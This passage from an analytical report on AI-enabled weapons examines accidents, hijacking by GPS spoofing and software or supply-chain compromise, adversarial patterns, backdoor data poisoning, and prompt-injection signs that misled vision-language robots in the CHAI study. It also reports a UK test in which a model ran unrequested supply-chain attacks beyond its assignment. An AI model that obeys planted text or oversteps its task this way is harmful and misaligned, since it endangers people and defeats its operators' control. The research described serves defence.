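There are good reasons to expect some AI-enabled weapons to cause fewer accidents per use than the weapons they replace. One reason is that software doesn't get tired or afraid. Scharre points to autopilots, which have made air travel safer, and thinks autonomous systems may well outperform people in the conditions their designers planned for. Software is also easier to correct across a whole force. Teaching thousands of soldiers to recognise a harvester takes months, but an army can send an improved model to thousands of drones in a day, though a bad update would spread just as fast.

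These advantages should be greatest where the target is distinctive, civilians are absent and someone can check the results, as is mostly the case when an interceptor attacks Shahed drones over empty countryside. But a cheap drone that searches a town for vehicles could easily have a higher accident rate than a drone with a pilot who can see the street.

The total number of accidents also depends on how many weapons armed forces use. If Ukraine's AI-guided strikes rose tenfold in 2026, as its defence ministry reported, and better software halved the accident rate per strike over the same period, there would still have been five times as many accidents. Cheaper and more accurate drones also make it worthwhile to attack targets that an army would once have ignored.

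More accidents with AI-enabled weapons wouldn't necessarily mean more harm overall. If an AI-guided drone replaces a barrage of shells that would have killed several bystanders, the deaths it prevents should be subtracted from those its accidents cause. But any accidental deaths add to the total harm if the drone is used in an attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Both will probably happen, and nobody has published figures showing which is more common.

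Accidents therefore seem very likely to become more numerous as these weapons spread, even if many of the weapons are safer per use. An armed force can avoid a good share of those accidents by fixing faults that its soldiers and engineers have already found, which the US Army often failed to do with Patriot. The hardest accidents to avoid will come from flaws that nobody has seen yet, and an army whose weapons have worked perfectly for years may be the least prepared for them.

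## Can an adversary take control of an autonomous weapon?

An adversary could probably take control of an autonomous weapon, since American testers have repeatedly taken control of ordinary weapon systems under development. In war, armies routinely throw enemy drones off course with radio interference, but there are very few documented cases of someone taking over an enemy aircraft and steering it, and the most famous one is still disputed.

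### Diversion and takeover

Ukraine's air force said that Russia launched 188 drones at the country on the night of 25 November 2024. It reported that it shot down 76 and lost track of about 95, probably because of electronic warfare (jamming and spoofing), and that five flew towards Belarus. Some of the 95 may have crashed by themselves or flown on unseen, so they can't all be counted as diverted. But the figures suggest that interference can matter as much as guns and missiles.

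Diverted drones also come down in countries that aren't fighting. In August 2025, one crashed in a field in southern Estonia. Estonian officials thought it was probably a Ukrainian drone headed for a target in Russia, and that Russian electronic warfare had pushed it off course. Nothing suggests that Russia steered it to that field, which would have been much harder than keeping it from its target.

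Some cases fall between disruption and control. If Ukrainian operators broadcast false positions calculated to turn Russian drones towards Belarus, they chose the drones' rough direction but not where they would land.

An expert quoted by RUSI, a defence think tank in London, describes hijacking as the level above spoofing and says the countries capable of it "do not really want to talk about" it. This is believable, because a state that reveals it can take over an enemy's missile gives the enemy a reason to fix the weakness. The missile's owner has little desire to publicise the loss either. The shortage of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that takeovers are rare, though it is not evidence that they are common.

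### The routes in

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Control it gives | How long it lasts | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control link | A radio signal that the weapon accepts as its operator's | Whatever the operator could do | As long as the attacker keeps the connection | Usually one weapon |
| Satellite navigation | A false signal that reaches the weapon | Influence over where it flies | While the weapon receives the signal | Many weapons for disruption, usually one for precise steering |
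| Onboard software and updates | The maker's update system, or the weapon during maintenance | Potentially everything the software controls | Until someone finds and replaces the bad software | Potentially a whole fleet |
| Supply chain | Influence over a part or program before delivery | Anything from a hidden weakness to full control | Possibly the weapon's whole life | Every weapon with that part |
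| Command network | An account on the network, or a flaw in it | Influence over the orders and data that weapons receive | Until someone notices | Potentially every connected weapon |
| Captured unit | Possession of one weapon | That weapon, and knowledge of others like it | Until the design changes | One directly, perhaps a fleet later |

An attacker who targets the control link or satellite navigation has to get a signal to the weapon while it is in use. Attacks through software, suppliers or the command network can start months earlier and on another continent, and they are the most likely to affect many weapons at once.

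### The control link

A remotely piloted drone follows commands that arrive by radio. To take it over through this link, an attacker has to send commands that the drone accepts as genuine. Encryption makes the real commands unreadable to outsiders, and authentication lets the drone check who sent them. If a drone has neither, anyone nearby with the right equipment can easily take it over.

Zeniewski writes in *UAVs at crossroads of modern warfare and cyber security*, a feature for the military publisher Janes, that most consumer drones have only rudimentary security. This matters because both sides in Ukraine have adapted civilian drones for war. Larger military drones, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, generally have strong encryption and secure data links.

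An attacker who takes over a drone's controls faces the same problems as its operator, such as losing the signal to hills or jamming. If the drone has last-mile autonomy, the attacker may also gain control too late, after it has locked on to a target. Taking over one drone doesn't normally give access to others, unless the army has carelessly used the same key for all of them.

### The Texas demonstration

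The best public demonstration of hijacking by spoofing took place on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe how their team from the University of Texas at Austin misled a small drone about its position, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The drone weighed about 10 pounds and resembled models that police forces used. It relied on civilian GPS signals, which anyone can imitate because they are neither encrypted nor authenticated.

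The drone was supposed to hover about 60 feet above the ground. The team transmitted false GPS signals from a hilltop about 620 metres away, and the drone's receiver accepted them. When the false signals indicated that the drone was rising, its autopilot made it descend to compensate. A safety pilot stood by to stop it from drifting out of control.

The drone took its height from an altimeter rather than GPS, but its software still used GPS to estimate how fast it was moving up or down. The attack made that speed estimate false, which was enough to bring the drone down. A second sensor isn't much protection if the first can still influence the result.

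The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) announced that an outsider could "commandeer" a drone. The word is fair, but the control was brief. Shepard and colleagues write that crashing a drone with a spoofer is not difficult, but controlling it precisely certainly is. An autopilot normally keeps a drone on course by comparing its measured position with the planned one. Once spoofing makes the measurement false, the attacker has to keep the drone on course instead. To do this, the attacker must track the drone's true position in real time to within metres, model how its autopilot responds, and make a good guess about where it is meant to go.

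The Texas team had advantages that an enemy wouldn't have. Their university owned the drone, they could see it, and it was hovering in a known place. A weapon flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres every second, and the people trying to steer it may not know its mission. But spoofing equipment may have improved in the 14 years since the test. In 2012 Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers could each build a similar spoofer from scratch with a year of work.

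AI could reduce how precisely an attacker needs to control a weapon. To crash an ordinary drone into a particular building, an attacker has to steer it all the way there, but a weapon that finds its own targets steers itself over the last few metres. If a false position made it search the wrong valley, it might attack any vehicle there that matched its target profile. The attacker would still have to direct it to the intended valley and know what was parked there. No published test seems to have tried this. It also wouldn't work on a weapon that navigates by camera instead of satellite, as some drones in Ukraine do.

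### Iran and the RQ-170

The most famous claim of a hijacked military drone involves an American RQ-170, a stealthy surveillance drone that the CIA had been flying. Iran displayed it in December 2011. The only visible sign of harm was minor damage to the underside, probably from a rough landing.

An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran first jammed the drone's links to its operators, which made it fly home to Afghanistan on autopilot. Iran then supposedly fed it false GPS coordinates, so that it landed in Iran while its instruments showed it was almost home.

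Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable". The drone should have been using encrypted military GPS signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. Some experts have suggested that Iran could have jammed the military signals and imitated only the civilian ones, if the drone was programmed to fall back on them. But nobody outside the programme knows whether it was.

The Texas test, six months later, made Iran's account of capturing the RQ-170 sound more plausible than it should have. The test showed that spoofing could move a drone that depended on civilian GPS, but it is unclear whether the RQ-170 did. The aircraft might also have survived intact if it had lost its link, malfunctioned and come down gently by itself. Inside GNSS, a magazine about satellite navigation, noted at the time of the Texas test that neither the CIA nor the Department of Defense had explained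 the loss. The drone's flight records could probably settle the matter, but Iran has the aircraft and an interest in claiming that it hijacked it.

If Iran's account is true, this was a hijacking, because Iran decided where the drone went. But the drone was built to take pictures, so it still wouldn't be a case of someone turning a weapon on its owner.

### Software, suppliers and captured drones

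Even well-protected drones such as the Reaper and the TB2 can be vulnerable if an attacker compromises their software updates, ground stations or supply chains, according to Zeniewski. Updates are a convenient route because the weapon is supposed to accept them. An attacker who got a malicious update approved could in principle change what the weapon attacks, or leave it working normally until a chosen date.

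An adversary could make 1,000 identical drones fail together after many perfect flights, as a shared flaw could by accident, but the adversary would choose when. They could also tamper with the examples a weapon's model learns from, without touching the weapon.

In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with a chip, a radio or a piece of purchased software before it is installed in a weapon. A single supplier may serve many weapons, so one corrupted part can end up in all of them. But the attacker may not know which weapon a chip will go into, and a part that only causes failures doesn't let anyone choose a target. To take full control, the attacker would need to know a lot about the finished weapon or have a way to communicate with it later.

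An enemy that captures a weapon has time to examine it, as Ukrainian specialists did with the Zaporizhzhia drones, and could find a radio key or a programming error that exists in every drone of that type. An army loses drones every day and can't be sure what the enemy has learned from them, which is a larger danger than the enemy gaining a single drone.

### What American testers managed to do

The best evidence that outsiders can hack into weapons comes from official tests. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reviewed tests that the Pentagon carried out between 2012 and 2017. Testers found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all of the major weapon systems under development. They often took full or partial control with fairly simple tools.

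In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third took over the operators' terminals, watched what the operators saw in real time, and could manipulate the system. One team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

Operators did not notice most of this. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without detection, and another went undetected even though it was deliberately "noisy". In one case the alarm software identified the intruders, but it always showed red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal.

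Program officials already knew about some of these vulnerabilities. In one system, they had fixed only one of the 20 found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same ones again to take control.

Several officials objected that the tests were unrealistic because the testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. This is reasonable for some of the results. One system, for example, kept remote attackers out and failed only against insiders and people who could physically reach it. But the testers also worked under limits that an enemy wouldn't face. Most tests lasted days or weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, while a determined state could spend years on one weapon. The teams also generally didn't look at counterfeit parts or industrial control equipment.

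The 2018 report is weaker evidence about hijacking than its most quoted lines suggest. It keeps the weapons' names secret, and "control of the system" could mean control of anything from maintenance software to guns. None of the published examples describes testers aiming or firing a weapon. The makers could also have fixed the problems before delivery. The tests do show that many weapons had poor defences against intruders, and that their crews often couldn't tell when someone had got in.

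### Have the weapons become more secure?

By the time of GAO's follow-up report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), the Pentagon had begun to do more security testing. But of the five weapon programmes whose contracts GAO examined, three had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. This was a serious omission, because contractors have to deliver only what the contract says. The Army published guidance on the problem in 2022. The Navy told GAO in May 2026 that it expected to finish its own guidance, which will also cover the Marine Corps, by the end of fiscal year 2028.

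Programmes meant to deliver weapons quickly are a particular concern. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), only four of 19 such programmes had completed, or planned to complete, the main cybersecurity assessments before they moved to their next stage. The year before, the figure was three of 12. Several others planned to test later than the guidance recommended, when flaws usually cost more to fix.

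The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, is slightly more encouraging. The office judged six of 12 systems able to survive the attacks they were likely to face, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. Of the other six, four failed and two passed only partly, mainly because they were vulnerable to cyber-attack. Twelve systems are too few to tell whether the improvement from 30% to 50% is real. If the true rate were still 30%, six or more would pass about one time in eight.

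But staff cuts at the testing office since May 2025 limit how deeply it can examine weapons, according to a GAO report covered in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A drop in reported vulnerabilities over the next few years could therefore result from safer weapons or from having fewer testers.

### The Army's command network

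An attacker who controls the command network may not need access to any weapon. If an intruder moved a friendly unit on the digital map or added a false target to a list, the army's own weapons might attack the wrong people while working as designed.

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control platform (NGC2) shows how such a network can start out insecure. It connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and its developers include the technology companies Anduril and Palantir. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed a memo on an early version. According to Reuters' *Battlefield Systems by Palantir, Anduril Panned by Army*, the memo says, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." The memo also says the Army couldn't verify the software, and recommends treating the platform as "very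 high risk".

These weaknesses make each other worse. If every user can see everything, one stolen account exposes the whole network, and the theft may go unnoticed if nobody can monitor what users do. If nobody can verify the software, an intruder might not need an account.

The Army replied that it had already dealt with several of the risks (Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). Its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the Army had worked with the developer to sort and mitigate the vulnerabilities. Collins (2025) describes the risks as "resolved", which is a stronger claim than "mitigated". The memo and the Army's reply may not conflict, since the memo described a prototype and security reviews are meant to find flaws in prototypes. dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2* notes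 that the Army found the problems before a planned test of the platform with a whole division.

By July 2026, soldiers were using NGC2 in a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* declares it "ready to scale". It now combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army leaders told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning and that they had excluded vendors who couldn't meet the requirements. The claim about cybersecurity is hard to reconcile with a memo that found "critical deficiencies" in basic security controls. The exclusion of vendors is more reassuring, though 60 is still a lot to monitor.

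Nobody has reported an enemy breaking into NGC2, and the published parts of the memo don't describe anyone redirecting a weapon. A public retest by people outside the programme would be better evidence than the memo, which is out of date, or the Army's reply.

### Giving up the radio link

Armies are already adopting weapons without radio links to get around jamming, and this design also prevents an enemy from seizing control of the weapon by radio. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no antennas for communicating with an operator and navigated by camera, so an enemy could not impersonate their operator or divert the drones with false satellite signals.

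The drones still had other weaknesses. Someone had to load software, images and a destination before launch, and anyone who could corrupt those could have sent the drones elsewhere. Ukraine could also study the ones that failed to explode.

Removing the link also makes every other kind of hijacking worse, because the owner can't call the weapon back. Suppose an army flies 10,000 drones with a radio link. The enemy seizes five of them through it. Another 20 head for the wrong target because of a bad update or a false position, and operators notice in time to stop 15. These numbers are invented, but they make the choice clearer:

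- With the link: 5 seized + 5 not stopped = 10 wrong attacks
- Without the link: 0 seized + 20 not stopped = 20 wrong attacks

In this example, the link is worth keeping. If the enemy learned to seize 30 drones instead of five, there would be 35 wrong attacks with the link, and the army would do better without it. Heavy jamming can also make the link do more harm than good. If operators could reach only three of the 20 drones, there would be 22 wrong attacks with the link and 20 without it.

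Whether to keep the link therefore depends on how good the enemy is at seizing links and how often a recall order would get through, and no armed force has published figures for either. Near the front line in Ukraine, where jamming is intense and drone flights are short, an armed force may lose little by giving up the link. The case for giving it up is much weaker for a loitering munition that searches for hours over an area with civilians in it. One compromise is a link that can only cancel an attack, so that an enemy who seized it could waste the weapon but not redirect it.

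### AI as an attacker's tool

Breaking into a weapon takes skilled people a lot of time, and AI could reduce the amount of skilled work needed. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the newest models were doing better on its hacking tasks than the earlier trend predicted.

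AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In a simulation, the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked it to. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

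That is more than a fourfold increase, but the figure reflects both a model's skill and its tendency to break the rules, since a model that could carry out the attack but stuck to its assignment would have counted as not doing it. An attacker who explicitly asked for such an attack might succeed more often than this rate.

AISI did not test weapons in these experiments. Military systems often use unusual hardware, encrypted radios and networks with no direct connection to the internet, and an AI model can't learn much about a secret guidance computer from public sources. But GAO's 2018 findings suggest that this protection is weaker than it sounds. Several weapons used commercial or open-source software that still had its default passwords, which testers found online.

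AI will probably help attackers least with the attacks that are common in Ukraine today, such as spoofing. A spoofer needs a transmitter near enough to the drone and a good idea of where the drone is, and better hacking skills provide neither. AI should help most with attacks on software, suppliers and command networks, which largely involve reading code and trying things. These are also the attacks that can reach a whole fleet.

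Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and they have the advantage of owning the code, but weapons are slow to repair. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days, but that fully testing a fix could take months. If AI lets attackers exploit a newly published flaw within hours, an army with such a weapon has to choose between using it with a known flaw and installing a fix that nobody has fully tested.

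## Can an adversary mislead the AI without taking over the machine?

An adversary can mislead a weapon's AI without touching its controls, by putting something deceptive in front of the camera or into the data the model learns from. Researchers have done this to commercial drones and small robots, and in simulations. The attempts seen in war are much cruder. Russian forces have painted zebra stripes on trucks, for example, but nobody has shown publicly that the stripes work.

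These attacks need no stolen password or false radio signal. The weapon's software runs as its makers designed it and reaches the wrong answer.

### How a tiny change can move a score

The invented drone from earlier sections gave an object raw scores of 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for car, which made it "tank, 94%". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the tank score is just a weighted sum of the brightness of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who knows the weights changes each pixel by 0.005, too little for a person to notice, and always in the direction that lowers the score:

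- Change in the tank score: 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 5
- New tank score: 4 − 5 = −1
- Tank's new share, if the other scores stay the same: e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.37 / 4.09 ≈ 9%

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.05. The attack works because all 10,000 changes move the score in the same direction. A real network is far more complicated than one sum, but it often behaves roughly like one when the changes are small.

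The same method can hide a tank or make a friendly truck look like an enemy tank, but it works much better on digital images than outdoors. A printer can't reproduce such fine differences, the camera adds noise, and the drone may arrive from an unexpected angle. For outdoor use, researchers therefore make large, bold patterns and adjust them to work in simulations of many angles and kinds of light. People can see these patterns but may not realise what they are for.

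### The FlyTrap umbrella

The best recent outdoor test involved drones that follow a person automatically. In *FlyTrap*, a study from the University of California, Irvine, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on an umbrella that draw such a drone towards whoever is holding it.

A tracking drone's software draws a box around the person in each video frame. If the box shrinks, the software treats the person as having moved away, and the drone flies forward until the box returns to its original size. The umbrella's pattern makes the software draw the box around a small part of the umbrella instead of the whole person. An object's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance, so a box half as tall as it should be would bring a drone from 12 metres away to 6 metres. With some of the patterns, the box shrinks further as the drone approaches, so the drone continues to fly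 closer.

The study's most quoted result, a 100% success rate, comes from tests in which the team knew exactly which tracking model the drone used. For safety, someone carried the drone forward instead of flying it, stopping when the box returned to its original size. The starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres, so in some trials the drone was already within the 9 metres that counted as success for capture with a net gun. More impressively, two of the patterns brought the drone to within half a metre from every starting distance, which patterns without the shrinking effect never did.

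The team then flew three commercial drones whose software they had not seen, ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, which started 12 metres away, came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never crashed. The DJI Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir X1 in eight. These two drones are very light and follow from only about 2 metres. In one demonstration, the person hit the drone with the umbrella. Ten flights per drone is a small sample, so six successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

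Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and its pattern contained a shape like a standing person. The other umbrellas failed, which suggests that the drones were reacting to the pattern rather than to any open umbrella. It also means that a pattern made for one model often fails on another.

Xie and colleagues also used recorded video to test alarms that other researchers had designed to detect attacks like this. One alarm detected the ordinary FlyTrap pattern 61% of the time, but a version adjusted to evade it only 3% of the time. Another detected 52% of the adjusted attacks, but it also went off for a plain umbrella 66% of the time.

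Xie says in *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* that an attacker "could actually control the drone's behavior", but in these experiments the attacker controlled only how close the drone came. Pulling a drone closer would help someone capture a surveillance drone, but it would not protect the target of an explosive one. The article reports that DJI received the findings and said its products are not intended for military use.

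Distance would also make a weapon harder to mislead. The team found the patterns worked on video taken within about 20 metres and might work at 30 or 40. Ukraine's tests of guidance modules in September 2026 required drones to lock on from at least 500 metres. With the same camera, a pattern would have to be 25 times as wide to look as large at 500 metres as it does at 20. A smaller pattern could still take effect as the drone closed in, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 20 metres in about 0.7 seconds, leaving it little time to change course.

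### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning starts long before the weapon flies. Suppose an attacker adds pictures to a collection that the drone's makers will use to train their model. In these pictures, tanks with a certain square marker are labelled "car". The network learns to associate the marker with cars, just as it might learn to associate mud with tanks. Months later, someone attaches the marker to a real tank, and the drone ignores the tank. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the marker is its trigger.

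Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears, as *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) explains. A model that makes no mistakes on 10,000 pictures without the trigger could still be wrong on every picture that contains it.

*BadDet+* (2026) describes earlier work that defined four kinds of backdoor attack on software that finds objects in images. The trigger can make the model miss an object, mislabel it, change the labels throughout the picture, or report an object that isn't there. An attacker could use these to protect his own tanks, make a friendly vehicle look hostile, or create a false target at a chosen place. He could also leave the trigger unused until an important battle, when it could affect every drone that runs the model.

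The most relevant experiment comes from the Dutch research organisation TNO. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) built a small collection of pictures of military and civilian vehicles, then poisoned it with visible square patches that someone could print and attach to a tank. They were worried because military developers increasingly rely on public image collections and pre-trained models. The attack worked only when they poisoned a substantial share of the pictures, and they question how practical it would be.

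The share of training pictures an attacker must poison matters less than whether he can get them into the training set. Suppose he has to poison 10%. The TNO-led camouflage study described earlier used 24 training photographs for each of 15 vehicle types, or 360 in all, so 36 bad ones would be enough. But an army that took its own photographs could easily check all 360 by eye. Nobody would check every picture in a public collection of a million, but the attacker would have to add 100,000 bad ones. He might do better to publish a model that already has a backdoor and hope that a weapons maker builds on it, though the maker's further training could weaken the backdoor.

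The trigger also has to work outdoors. Many early experiments edited a marker into digital images, which *CIS-BA* (2025) says limits their effect in the real world. *DETOUR* (2026) used a real mug as the trigger and trained the model on views of it from several angles and at different sizes and positions. It reports that the mug then set off the backdoor reliably for cameras at varying distances and angles.

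A mug is far too small for a drone to recognise from hundreds of metres away, and a bigger trigger would be easier for the enemy to notice. A common object could also appear in the makers' own tests and reveal the backdoor. *FIGhost* (2025) notes another problem, that a physical trigger keeps working until someone removes it. If hundreds of tanks carried the same strange square and drones kept ignoring them, the drones' owner would probably work out why.

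### Signs that give orders

Some newer robots run on vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and reply in text. The model receives an instruction from the robot's owner and a picture from the robot's camera, and its reply determines what the robot does. The model can also read signs in the picture, but it cannot reliably distinguish the owner's orders from words a stranger has put in the scene. Researchers call it prompt injection when an attacker uses such words to misdirect the model.

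In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether misleading signs could fool two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5. In one simulation, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs. Without an attack, it always chose the safer roof. When the team put a sign on the dangerous roof saying that it was safe to land there, the drone chose that roof in 92% of runs.

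They also tested a small real robot car with another vehicle blocking its way. A printed sign told it to go ahead. The results below show how often the model chose to drive forward:

| Model | No sign | Sign on the other vehicle | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL2.5 | 17% | 54% | 42% |

The percentages appear to count the model's answers to photographs from the car's camera, not collisions. In one answer, GPT-4o wrote that the car could hit something if it moved forward, then told the car to move forward because the sign suggested that doing so was safe. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was generally easier to mislead because it reads text better. If so, better models may be more vulnerable, unless their makers train them to ignore such signs.

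The experiment closest to targeting used CloudTrack, software that finds a described object in a drone's video. Researchers put the police department's name on an ordinary black car in simulated images and asked CloudTrack to find a police car, and it picked the ordinary car. On similar images that they had not used to design the attack, the trick worked 91% of the time with GPT-4o and about 67% with InternVL2.5. If the drone were armed and the description were of an enemy vehicle, an attacker could use this trick to choose who gets hit, which would be a hijacking.

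These results depend on assumptions that favour the attackers, who knew the instructions the robot's owner gave the model and could test signs on the same model beforehand. Less carefully designed signs often failed. In the landing task, the best wording in plain colours worked on GPT-4o about 26% of the time, compared with 73% when the team also optimised the colours. Both models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones. The team tested only written signs, though speech might also work on a robot that accepts spoken commands.

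Other published success rates warrant caution for a related reason. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes its figures as an upper bound because the hostile text was put directly into the robot's list of observations instead of being read by a camera.

Simple protections can also work well in a laboratory. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tried 20 hostile texts on a sorting robot in three layouts. A warning in the robot's instructions was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model, and hiding all text from the model was 100% effective. But hiding text also prevents the robot from using labels. This would hardly matter for a drone that hunts tanks, but it might be serious if the drone couldn't read "ambulance" on the side of a van.

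Written orders probably can't mislead most AI-enabled weapons today. According to Ukrainian officials, the software in the Zaporizhzhia drones recognised certain kinds of object. A narrow model like that doesn't follow written instructions. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) warn in *Embodied AI* that someone might design a scene or a text that makes a robot act dangerously, but they also say that fully autonomous military robots are not yet widely used in combat.

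Decision-support software may be exposed sooner, because armed forces already use language models to process intelligence. An enemy who knew that such a model was processing public posts or captured documents could hide instructions in them. There is no public case of this happening in targeting.

### Decoys and zebra trucks

Armies deceived each other long before AI. An inflatable tank can attract a missile because it looks real to people, and a net can make a real tank hard for them to see. Neither trick requires knowledge of the enemy's software.

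A pattern aimed at AI doesn't have to fool a person. Anyone who looked at the FlyTrap umbrella would see someone holding an umbrella, and an officer reviewing the video could immediately reject the software's mistake. So these attacks are most dangerous when nobody reviews the picture, as with a drone that has no link to its operator. Some attacks overlap with ordinary deception, since a person might also believe that the black car with a police department's name on it was a police car.

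Like an accidental flaw, a pattern that fools one drone has a good chance of affecting every other drone that uses the same model, until the makers retrain that model.

In June 2026 Russian military trucks painted with black-and-white stripes appeared on roads in occupied Ukraine, where Ukraine was attacking supply vehicles with Hornets and other drones. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, experts said the paint was meant to confuse the drones' AI. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin, who worked on the 2012 spoofing test, thought it could be more effective than many people realise, because the trucks no longer look like the pictures the AI was trained on. He expected each design to work only briefly before Ukraine retrained its software, and Russia would then change the paint again. Photographs soon showed a truck with swirls instead of stripes.

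Painting the truck is a deliberate use of distribution shift. Unlike FlyTrap, it requires no knowledge of the model, but the painters can only hope that the model misses the truck, because they can't choose what mistake it will make.

The Ukrainian publication Defence Express doubts that the stripes help. They would hardly affect a human operator, who might not even see them through a thermal camera, according to Vesti.bg's Bulgarian report *Тактика от 100 години* ("A tactic from 100 years ago"). Brave1, the Ukrainian defence technology group, told RFE/RL that a person always authorises strikes, that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage, and that Ukraine keeps adapting.

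The paint might help a little even if a person approves every strike. With the Hornet, AI may flag a vehicle before an operator selects it, so an operator watching several drones could miss a truck that the software hadn't flagged. Measuring the effect would require comparing how often drones hit striped and unstriped trucks on the same roads, and nobody has published such figures.

Ukraine's response could also endanger civilians, who use the same roads. If Ukraine trained its models to classify a much wider range of trucks as military, the models could become more likely to flag civilian trucks. The enemy's camouflage could therefore cause accidents even if it didn't protect any military vehicles.

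### How practical are these attacks in war?

Most of these attacks will probably be impractical on a battlefield. Mud or a thermal camera could defeat a printed pattern. Attackers may have only one chance against an approaching drone, and they usually don't know which model it runs. Software updates can also ruin months of their work. The one outdoor test on commercial drones involved short distances and found one pattern that worked.

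But keeping the model secret offers only limited protection. Ukrainian specialists recovered unencrypted computers from the Zaporizhzhia drones, and an army that obtains a complete model in this way can test patterns on it as often as it likes. Many weapons makers may also start from the same public models, which an attacker can download. FlyTrap also worked on commercial drones whose software the team had never examined.

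Trying to fool the AI is also cheap. If it costs $100 to paint a $50,000 truck, the paint pays for itself by saving one truck in 500. An attacker who wants to make a weapon hit a particular vehicle on the weapon's own side needs a much higher chance of success, because he has to get the pattern onto or near that vehicle and be sure the weapon won't attack his own forces instead.

Armies will therefore probably use these methods mostly to hide things, as Russia already seems to be trying to do. People have drawn small commercial drones to a chosen spot outdoors, but there is no public case of anyone doing this to a weapon in war. There is also no public case of a poisoned model or a written instruction redirecting a weapon, though such a case would be hard to recognise from the wreckage.

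## What could a hijacked weapon do, and could it start a war?

A hijacked weapon could attack its owner's troops, and a hijacked fleet could in theory do so all at once. There is no public case of either with an AI-enabled weapon. A hijacking or an accident could also start a war, but probably only if people died and the states involved were already close to fighting.

### Turning a weapon on its own side

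Scharre warns of "mass fratricide", in which many autonomous weapons turn on friendly forces because of hacking or a fault. He thinks enemies would have strong incentives to attempt it. For a hijacker to succeed, five things have to be true:

1. The attacker gets into the weapon, or into something that controls it.
2. Nobody notices before the attack.
3. The attacker can direct the weapon's force, not just crash it.
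4. A friendly target is within reach.
5. The weapon strikes before anyone can stop it.

Breaking in is the most plausible part of a hijacking, since American testers often took control of weapon systems under development, and often went unnoticed. Staying hidden in a weapon that an army already uses may be harder. A routine update could remove the attacker's software by chance, and if the attacker waits for an important battle, the software has to survive every update until then.

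There is much less evidence that an outsider can direct a weapon's force. No published report of the American tests describes anyone aiming or firing a weapon, and the people who misled commercial drones outdoors mostly controlled only the drones' height or distance. But a weapon that picks its own targets may need less steering, because its own software would do the aiming if an attacker could change what it treats as hostile.

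Whether a hijacker could hit a friendly target depends on the weapon. A long-range loitering munition spends most of its flight over enemy territory, so a hijacker would have to seize it early or turn it round. Short-range drones take off near their own troops, so friendly targets are within reach from the start. Air-defence systems are probably the most dangerous to lose, because most of the aircraft around them are friendly. Over Iraq in 2003, for example, someone who could alter how a Patriot battery identified aircraft would have had plenty of friendly targets.

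The time available to stop an attack varies as well. A single-use drone strikes only once, so a warning after the strike is too late. An air-defence battery can fire repeatedly, but its crew can shut it down after the first mistake if they still control it. Scharre credits human operators with preventing more accidents this way after the two Patriot shootdowns.

All five conditions have to hold in the same attack. If each had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, an attempt would succeed about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). These odds are invented, but they show why a plan with plausible steps can still be unlikely to work. Persistence helps, since an enemy who made 50 independent attempts at these odds would have about an 80% chance of at least one success. But real attempts are rarely independent, because an army that discovers one intrusion will usually look for others.

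### A drone, a fleet and a crewed unit

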